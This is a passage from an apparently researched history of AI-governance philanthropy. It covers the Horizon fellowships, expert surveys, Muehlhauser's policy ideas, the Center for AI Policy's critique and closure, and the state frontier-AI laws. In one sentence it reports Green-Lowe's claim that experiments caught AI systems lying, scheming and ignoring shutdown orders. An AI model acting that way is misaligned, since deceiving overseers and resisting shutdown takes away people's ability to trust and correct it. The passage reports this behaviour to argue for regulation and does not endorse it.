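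That reply is good for Horizon after it became independent, but weaker for the first cohort. Its members had applied to a programme under Open Philanthropy's name and explained how their plans fitted its goals. One of them had gone to the office of Heinrich, who was among Schumer's three partners.

Zwetsloot gave the Chronicle a fuller answer a few weeks later, saying that Horizon took no policy positions and did not teach any to its fellows, who decided with their hosts what to work on. Some fellows were studying how to audit AI tools for equity, the sort of present-day problem the critics wanted Congress to address. Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. As for the fellows from AI companies, he said that some former employees were quite critical of those companies because of what they had seen there.

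The accusation about company interests is the weaker of the two. It holds only if the fellows steered Congress away from rules it would otherwise have passed, but the findings were about where people worked and who paid them. Licensing could protect large companies from smaller competitors, but it would also bind the large ones, and Blumenthal could have favoured it without any fellow's help. The concern about a funder's agenda is harder to dismiss, because it could be true even if no one gave instructions. If most of the Senate's AI specialists come through one programme, its standards for a good specialist will affect which risks senators hear about.

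### Scrutiny since 2025

In 2025 the Washington Examiner returned to the subject of Horizon, focusing more narrowly on export controls. According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow had supported such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers them. Both received offers to continue working in government.

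Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had also hosted a fellow. His office had worked with Elizabeth Warren's on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China, and in August he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

The most useful question, what the fellow contributed to the bill, therefore remains open. Banks is far from Open Philanthropy politically and has his own reasons to be tough on China. The fellow may have suggested the bill, tidied up its technical definitions or worked on something else.

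Horizon told the newspaper that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum" and that the host organisation alone decided what a fellow worked on. The Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and found that the conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited fellows. Some fellows had published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. These facts are good evidence that Horizon was not partisan and did not apply a strict test of belief. Horizon also said it did not screen applicants for ideological alignment, which suggests that it had moved away from the 2021 form of selection.

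Horizon's funding also appeared to have become more varied. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* found $30.1 million in grants from 11 grantmakers in tax filings for 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39%. The next two largest grantmakers, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, gave $14 million between them, but they pass on money for other donors, and the filings do not show whose. Horizon says it takes no money from companies or governments, according to fundsforNGOs.

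### Holding a programme without a policy to account

Stretton told the Examiner that the fellowships were a conflict of interest, with the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". This is too simple, because Horizon is not an AI company, but the ethics rules do fit it badly. They are written for sponsors with a recognisable interest, such as an oil company, whose fellow a Senate office can keep away from drilling bills. An office that takes a Horizon fellow can't keep the fellow away from AI in the same way, because it wanted the fellow for AI work.

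Having no policies to promote gave the programme some protection. An outsider could not point to a bill that Horizon had sent its fellows to pass. A fellow who came to think the worries about catastrophe were foolish could say so, and apparently some did.

The lack of a stated aim also made the programme harder to judge. If a trade association places a fellow and an amendment it favours passes, a reporter can investigate the connection. For this programme, almost any result is consistent with success, whether the fellow's senator supports a licensing law or opposes one. The funder has the same difficulty, which may be why Horizon's published results are mostly about placements and careers.

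Horizon's programme was harder to accuse of lobbying, but also harder to hold to account. Its defence against that accusation depended on Open Philanthropy not having decided which policies it wanted. Once Open Philanthropy or its other grantees began to favour particular bills, a fellow in a senator's office could be working on something that the people funding their salary wanted, even if nobody at Horizon ever mentioned it.

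Better disclosure would help without anyone having to guess at motives. When POGO ran its own congressional fellowship in 2018 and 2019, it published each fellow's pay, dates and supervising office. Fellows agreed not to work on anything that would benefit POGO, and POGO discussed only employment matters with them. Horizon could not ban related work without defeating its own purpose, but it could publish the original source of each fellow's funding and the bills or rules they worked on. Readers could then compare that list with what Horizon's donors were asking for at the time.

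## 2022–2026: concrete proposals appear, and critics say the funder waited too long

In 2021 Muehlhauser wrote that experienced people in AI governance agreed on very little. In 2022 Open Philanthropy commissioned a survey of such people's views on particular goals. ChatGPT came out soon afterwards and got legislators interested in AI, and by the end of 2025 California and New York had laws for the companies that build the most advanced systems. It became harder to say that nobody knew which policies to ask for. In 2025 the head of an advocacy group that Open Philanthropy had declined to support argued that funders should already have moved on from that position.

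### Fifty-three possible goals

The think tank Rethink Priorities ran the survey in October and November 2022. According to its report, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, it invited 229 people it had reason to think were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47%) replied. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible intermediate goals. They also described their "theory of victory", meaning the main plan by which humanity could manage transformative AI and get lasting good outcomes, and estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe.

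Asking about funding was useful for a grantmaker because someone can want better security at AI companies and still think a donor would waste money pursuing it. But the public announcement did not include the ratings, so it does not show which goals had broad support or where respondents disagreed. Readers had to request access to a folder and follow rules about sharing its contents. In July 2023 co-author Michael Aird opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because he had changed his mind about the risks and benefits, but the sharing rules stayed in place.

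The survey also soon became outdated. A co-author commented that Rethink Priorities had unfortunately run it before ChatGPT and other events that opened "various policy windows", so later readers might find odd omissions.

A second survey was easier for outsiders to use. In 2023 Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues at GovAI, one of Open Philanthropy's grantees, asked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should adopt each of 50 safety practices. *New Survey* reported that most respondents agreed with every practice but one. The full paper, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, reports 51 replies to 92 invitations. All but one respondent thought companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit it.

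Muehlhauser's veterans had disagreed about very broad questions, such as whether faster AI progress was good or bad. The GovAI results suggest that people could agree on precautions without settling such questions, but the results do not show that the same people wanted laws. An expert might think every company should hire an auditor and also worry that Congress would write a bad audit requirement and never fix it.

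### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

In April 2023 Muehlhauser published *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*. He recalled that he had earlier said it was hard to know which goals would clearly help, and wrote that "much has changed since then". He didn't list the changes, but he mentioned recent advances in AI and said that many people had been asking him for policy ideas. In a paragraph added on 18 April, he said he thought the United States generally regulates too much, but he made an exception for a technology that half of its own experts thought had a reasonable chance of causing something as bad as human extinction.

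Most of the ideas concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. He suggested that one way to define them was by the computing power used in training, such as the amount $1 billion could buy in 2023.

| Idea | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Export controls on frontier models | Stop the riskiest models from spreading |
| Security features on advanced chips | Let governments check compliance or shut chips down in an emergency |
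| Tracking of advanced chips, and licences for large clusters of them | Reveal who has enough computing power to train a frontier model |
| Licences to develop frontier models | Reveal who is building them and control their spread |
| Strict information security | Prevent theft or leaks, including during training |
| Safety tests, some by independent auditors | Hold the most capable models to a higher standard |
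| Money for particular kinds of safety research | Help safety methods keep up with AI's abilities |
| Money for research on defending computer systems | Make models harder to steal |
| A narrow exemption from antitrust law | Let rival companies work together on safety |
| Incident reporting | Help regulators learn from harms and near misses |
| Clearer liability for developers | Give companies a reason to spend more on safety |
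| Ways to shut down large clusters quickly | Stop a dangerous training run |

Several of these proposals would increase a government's ability to act later. Muehlhauser thought creating the means to slow AI during the most dangerous period was more important than slowing it in 2023. The proposals therefore resembled his earlier grantmaking, which supplied officials with advisers, but they would also give officials chip registers and off switches.

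He warned that the ideas were his own opinions and not Open Philanthropy's, that none had received enough scrutiny, and that any of them might do more harm than good. Experts had begun to draft details for most of them, but as far as he knew none was ready to implement. He wrote that the post "isn't intended to (and shouldn't) convince anyone", and invited readers who could help develop or promote the ideas to fill in a form.

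A footnote shows that he was still unsure whether some policies would help or harm. In 2022 he weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories and AI research. By April 2023 recent analyses had persuaded him that these subsidies would probably do harm, partly by making transformative AI arrive sooner, though he added that more analysis could change his mind back. A funder that had spent heavily campaigning for subsidies in 2022 would have regretted it within a year, which gives some support for having waited on that issue.

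The economist Tyler Cowen replied on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023). He could accept some of the proposals if governments applied them liberally, but thought the chip features amounted to "a complete surveillance society" and would drive computing underground. Karnofsky had similarly warned in 2016 that regulation might push research underground or abroad. Cowen also opposed making developers liable for a technology with so many uses, and predicted that the chip proposal would damage effective altruism's reputation.

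Other people were publishing proposals by then. *AI policy ideas*, a reading list last updated in July 2023, includes papers on monitoring large training runs, regulating frontier models and reporting accidents, along with GovAI's advice to the American and British governments. In October its compiler noted that there was much more to include, such as a new CSET paper on regulating frontier AI. Some of the institutions that Open Philanthropy had funded before it had policies to propose were now producing proposals, as it had hoped. But someone still had to turn most of these proposals into bills and persuade legislators to vote for them.

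### Three researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a group in Washington that pressed Congress for strong AI safety laws. In 2025 he published seven posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, in which he estimated that three people were researching American AI governance for every one advocating for it. He thought the ratio should be reversed because, in his view, the main problem was already well understood. An AI executive who releases a model early gets much of the profit and glory but bears little of the harm if the model kills people, and changing that takes political power.

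He wanted companies to have to check with at least one other party before deploying a model that cost billions of dollars, such as an auditor, an insurer, a regulator, an employee with whistleblower protection or a lawyer worried about liability. He thought any of these would be better than leaving the decision to a chief executive with strong reasons to hurry.

Green-Lowe considered several reasons for waiting, the first being that nobody could be sure which policies would help. He thought such deep uncertainty was reasonable only at the very beginning of a field. It might have been too early for Gregor Mendel, the founder of genetics, to campaign for biodiversity laws, but nobody now needs to wait for more research before protecting a wetland. He argued that by 2025 researchers understood why training can give an AI goals its designers did not intend, and had caught AI systems in experiments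 lying, scheming and ignoring orders to shut down. He thought people could disagree about whether superintelligence would arrive in 2027 or 2047 and still agree that some regulation was better than none.

Green-Lowe also answered the objection that laws go out of date. In 2019, Open Philanthropy had preferred advice to proposals partly because the important details were still hard to foresee. Green-Lowe replied that the technology would be changing even faster in a few years, so waiting would not make laws easier to draft, and that a law that became useless in 2032 might still prevent an engineered pandemic in 2028.

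As for driving companies abroad, he pointed out that they already pay to stay in some of the most expensive places in America, and that their researchers would be reluctant to move their families to China. This addresses the risk of companies relocating but does not fully resolve Muehlhauser's 2020 worry about developers already working in other countries.

The other reasons for waiting were that AI safety groups did not yet know how to advocate well and had too few senior political people. Green-Lowe thought money and determination could solve both problems, and that more academic research would solve neither. He expected little benefit from waiting for better information and doubted that the opportunity would last.

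He supported all this with an estimate of costs. The strict system that CAIP proposed would cost the government about $60 million a year and the whole industry about $1 billion. If a law had a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life was worth $1 million, its value would be

0.001 × 1,000,000,000 × $1,000,000 = $1 trillion.

The calculation leaves out any chance that the law might make a catastrophe more likely, which had worried Muehlhauser. If that chance were also 0.1%, the benefit would disappear. Green-Lowe answered that anyone who still had this worry in 2025 should name a specific harm that could outweigh the benefits. That demand is fair, because a general feeling that policies might backfire is a poor reason to reject a particular audit rule, especially after Open Philanthropy had spent a decade funding people to find out whether they would.

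His ratio is less convincing. He counted policy research as research even when a Washington think tank did it, so much of CSET's work would count as research, although its staff regularly brief officials. No ratio is obviously correct either, because many advocates can use the same study and each can draw on several. His list of eleven "orphaned" policies is better evidence. Researchers had proposed them, often years earlier, but nobody had drafted them in detail or taken them to Congress.

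### Who chooses the grants

Green-Lowe suspected that funders preferred research because they employed researchers. He looked up the public profiles of grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy and four other AI safety funders and found one person with clear expertise in political advocacy. He counted five borderline cases as half an expert each and ten people with a little political experience as 15% each, which came to

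1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5 experts.

By a similar method he counted 19 researchers, almost four for every advocate.

The similarity between the two ratios doesn't show that one caused the other. A funder that had already decided to support research would sensibly hire people who could judge it. Public profiles can also miss relevant experience. Green-Lowe acknowledged that most funders sometimes consulted outside political experts, though he thought some of these were too junior. Still, a foundation with few experienced campaigners on its staff may struggle to tell good campaigns from bad ones, and so reject most of them. By Green-Lowe's account, Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after it finally decided not to fund CAIP.

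Green-Lowe was not a neutral observer. His first post asked readers to donate to CAIP, which was running out of money.

### The end of the Center for AI Policy

CAIP closed in 2025. In two years its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff. They drafted a model law that would require licences for developers of advanced AI and independent audits of their models, as well as smaller bills on subjects such as whistleblower protection. Three congressional offices accepted their edits to draft legislation, in one case giving a safety office more powers.

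A former employee who wrote an account of the closure said nobody really knew whether CAIP had made a difference. Its work depended on relationships that might have produced results later, and Open Philanthropy gave a similar justification for its own spending on fellowships and think tanks.

According to the same account, CAIP hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and lacked important skills such as technical expertise. A reorganisation fixed only some of this. Without a clear direction, staff developed different ideas of how to pursue the mission, and two members of the founding team left early. People who knew the funders told the former employee that these problems explained most of CAIP's difficulty in raising money. The former employee came to give the problems more weight, but still thought funders held advocacy to too high a standard.

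CAIP's rejection is therefore weak evidence that Open Philanthropy opposed advocacy, since a funder that liked advocacy might also have rejected a group with these problems. The account's wider figures are better evidence, though they are estimates by someone with a view on the question. By those estimates, advocacy received less than 3% of the money spent on AI safety, and more than ten programmes trained people for research while none trained them to go directly into advocacy.

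### The case for caution

Funders had reasons to be careful about advocacy. A failed research project usually just wastes money, but a failed campaign can leave behind a bad law or convince one political party that AI safety belongs to the other. According to the former employee, these risks were one of funders' two main concerns. The other was that a weak group might use up the limited attention congressional staff could give to the subject.

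The former employee thought CAIP had reduced the first risk by working with both parties, and argued that AI was becoming a political issue whatever advocates did. That weakens the case for staying away altogether, but it also makes a funder's choice of advocates more important, because a clumsy group does more damage when politicians are paying attention.

American tax law is another obstacle. Donors cannot deduct gifts to groups organised mainly for advocacy, and many foundations cannot give to them at all. A charity that gives too much to such groups may lose its own tax status. These rules, rather than anyone's opinion of research or advocacy, may therefore explain some of the imbalance between the two.

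Muehlhauser had answered some of these complaints in late 2024, before Green-Lowe's series appeared. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had limited money, staff and knowledge, and turned down most of the proposals it saw, often because another funder would suit them better. He added that outsiders should not assume a rejection meant the work was bad. In the previous year, his colleagues had helped to direct tens of millions of dollars from other donors to groups working on catastrophic risks. Money from other donors mattered because Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy.

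He also said that Open Philanthropy's AI staff spent almost no time promoting particular policies themselves. They funded people who developed and debated policies, some of whom wanted opposite ones. Hundreds of these grantees disagreed with Open Philanthropy on basic questions, including whether AI could cause a global catastrophe.

That is a good defence against the charge that the funder demanded obedience, but a weaker answer to Green-Lowe. Paying both sides of an argument makes sense while a funder is trying to learn who is right. Once it has a view, it is partly funding work against the outcome it wants. By then, Muehlhauser thought frontier AI companies were creating enormous risks and needed substantial regulation, and he said that grantees often supported policies that nearly all of those companies seemed to oppose. Yet he explained that most of the money still went to developing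 talent and basic knowledge, because he and his colleagues remained very uncertain about how large the risks were, when the worst might come and what could be done about them.

Open Philanthropy was confident that there should be rules for AI but unsure which ones. Senators can't stay in that position as long as researchers can, because they have to vote on particular bills.

### Capacity as one aim of three

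By 2025 Open Philanthropy was ready to say more about the rules it favored. Berger and Oehlsen divided its AI safety work into three parts. Visibility means finding out what advanced AI can do, for example by testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Safeguards are the technical methods and policies that prevent the worst outcomes. The third part was capacity, which had been the main strategy when there were few policies to support.

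They wrote that governments had many policy levers they "can and should use right now". The policy work they found valuable included California's SB 53 and a bipartisan bill in Congress, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. But they often found rules aimed at smaller harms too restrictive, and were usually sceptical of rules that would do little about the most extreme risks.

Berger and Oehlsen still saw a severe shortage of talented people and strong organisations, and they still treated disagreement among grantees as useful. One group they had funded found that AI could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, while RAND, another grantee, found that the models of the time did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack.

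They mentioned that as AI became more important to the economy, a new and well-financed opposition to many safety efforts had appeared. This helps Green-Lowe's case more than their own. Waiting meant that a bill that might have attracted little notice in 2020 now had to overcome opposition from companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Some people still argue for building capacity first. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulating in the short term while they build the capacity to respond later. It also argues that some policies would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. On that view, a government can build capacity and adopt some specific policies at the same time, so a funder would not have to finish one before starting on the other.

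### Karnofsky's list of projects

Karnofsky had left Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic by the time he talked to Wiblin in July 2025. He thought AI safety work had changed completely. The work used to require people who could invent their own research questions or persuade others to care, but there was now a great deal of "well-scoped object-level work", with a clear goal and a way to tell whether someone had reached it. He described 39 technical and non-technical projects he wanted to see.

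If he was right, it had become much easier to hand work to outside experts, because a project with a clear goal depends less on the worker's philosophy. In 2021, Muehlhauser had described the difficulty of handing off work as one of the bottlenecks.

Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and said he was not a neutral party. This conflict of interest matters most for his advice to consider working at an AI company. He believed the risk could not become low without government policy, but thought companies' practices were much easier to change than laws, because many stakeholders fight over every line of a law.

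He based this on Open Philanthropy's work for farm animals. Advocates had asked grocers and fast-food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, and after a few protests many agreed. Karnofsky thought at least half of the pledges had been kept, and called this probably the most successful programme Open Philanthropy had run. He wanted people to work out safety measures that AI companies could adopt without losing the race.

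The example supports his view of companies, but it also supports Green-Lowe's view of advocacy. The advocates succeeded by making a specific demand and embarrassing companies that refused. They settled for improving hens' lives without first agreeing on the ideal future of farming.

### What became law

In 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law on frontier AI, to prevent catastrophic harms from the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts to design a better approach. They delivered their final report in June 2025. The California Assembly's committee analysis says Wiener's next bill, SB 53, attempts to carry out the report's recommendations. The analysis calls the bill much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

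Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. He presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. According to the California Legislature's analysis, large developers must publish safety frameworks explaining how they manage the most serious risks, and transparency reports about their models. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law strengthens protection for employees who report safety violations. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains that developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk.

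New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but wrote that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", and agreed on changes with legislators. The changes brought the act closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The official text from the New York State Senate repeals and replaces the original article. Hochul signed that version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

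Under New York's law, an incident report must give the date, briefly explain what happened and why it counts as critical, and state whether the incident involved a model used inside the company. The public can also submit reports. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general enforces the law and private citizens cannot sue under it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that the delay until January 2027 gives companies more time to prepare.

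Illinois went further on audits in July 2026 with SB 315. According to Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks and transparency reports; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
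| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

States had adopted some of the milder ideas on Muehlhauser's list. The California and New York laws include incident reporting, and Illinois's provides for independent auditors. SB 53 also includes Green-Lowe's whistleblower protection. Neither California nor New York created licences for frontier models or a register of advanced chips, and New York's law bars private lawsuits, whereas both men had wanted stronger liability.

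SB 53 also sets up a group to design CalCompute, a public cloud platform for AI research and a kind of project Muehlhauser had thought would probably be unhelpful. In 2023 he guessed that a national research cloud would speed up AI in general and let more people train dangerously large models, though he said the details mattered. Berger and Oehlsen still named SB 53 as a valuable proposal. People who want a bill passed usually have to accept parts they dislike, and a funder that insisted on being sure about every clause would never support a bill.

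### Who can take credit

The analysis of SB 53 names Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sources. None of them is among the security institutions that received most of Open Philanthropy's early policy money. CSET could not have pushed for the bill because it does not lobby. Organisations of the kind that Green-Lowe thought funders had neglected did that work instead.

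Open Philanthropy may have supported some of that work. Berger and Oehlsen listed SB 53 among examples and said they had funded "some but not all" of them, without saying which. They endorsed the bill, but that is not evidence that their funding contributed to writing or passing it.

The case for an indirect contribution is better. SB 53 requires companies to publish safety frameworks, and several leading companies had already written such policies, which commit them to particular precautions if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Berger and Oehlsen said they valued the work that AI companies, the testing organisation METR and the Carnegie Endowment did to develop these policies, but again warned that they had funded only some of it. GovAI's survey had also shown that experts widely supported risk assessments and outside audits. Legislators in 2025 could build on all of this work,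 which was not available in 2017.

Experts also influenced the law directly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 adopts key elements of their report. The governor faced a decision, wanted help, and used the advice he got, which is how Open Philanthropy had expected good advice to matter. But he asked only because Wiener and his allies had put a bill on his desk. Their campaign failed, but it created the demand for expert advice that a second campaign then turned into law. That counts against finishing all the preparation before starting any advocacy.

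To credit Open Philanthropy with a particular clause, a historian would need to find out who drafted it, whose research they used and who paid for that research. The historian could ask the three groups behind SB 53 and the members of the expert panel.

### The money in 2026

The funder, by then called Coefficient Giving, stopped saving its money for later, as it had been inclined to do in 2018. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

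The head of this work explained that transformative AI might arrive within a few years and that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now was worth more than money in two years. Green-Lowe had made a similar point about political groups. There were also more promising projects than people to work on them, whereas from 2015 to 2021 Open Philanthropy had struggled to find enough good AI governance grants.

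Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to that point was $160 million, nearly three times CSET's first grant, for Resolution, a new organisation researching how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, was to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, $68 million over three. The totals are for technical work, security and field-building, so they are a poor guide to how much Coefficient Giving now spends on campaigns for legislation.

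Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, still offered money for research and training. The funder also had more money to direct from donors other than Good Ventures, its main donor, and this could help groups that did not suit Good Ventures. That money came to over $200 million across all its causes in 2025, more than double the year before, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026).

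In July 2026 the funder put Caleb Watney, its first managing director of public policy, in charge of its work on American AI policy. Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Open Philanthropy had supported early on. He began hiring "policy entrepreneurs" as well as grantmakers. His appointment partly addresses Green-Lowe's complaint about missing political experience, although Watney's background is in think tanks, which Green-Lowe tended to count as research.

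In Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Watney described the job in terms similar to those on the CSET grant page. He said the moment called for wise and capable institutions, many of which did not exist yet, and that philanthropy should make sure there were "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and thoughtful people to debate them. Muehlhauser, who had helped recruit him, renamed his own team AI Governance & International Policy and began handing over the American grants.
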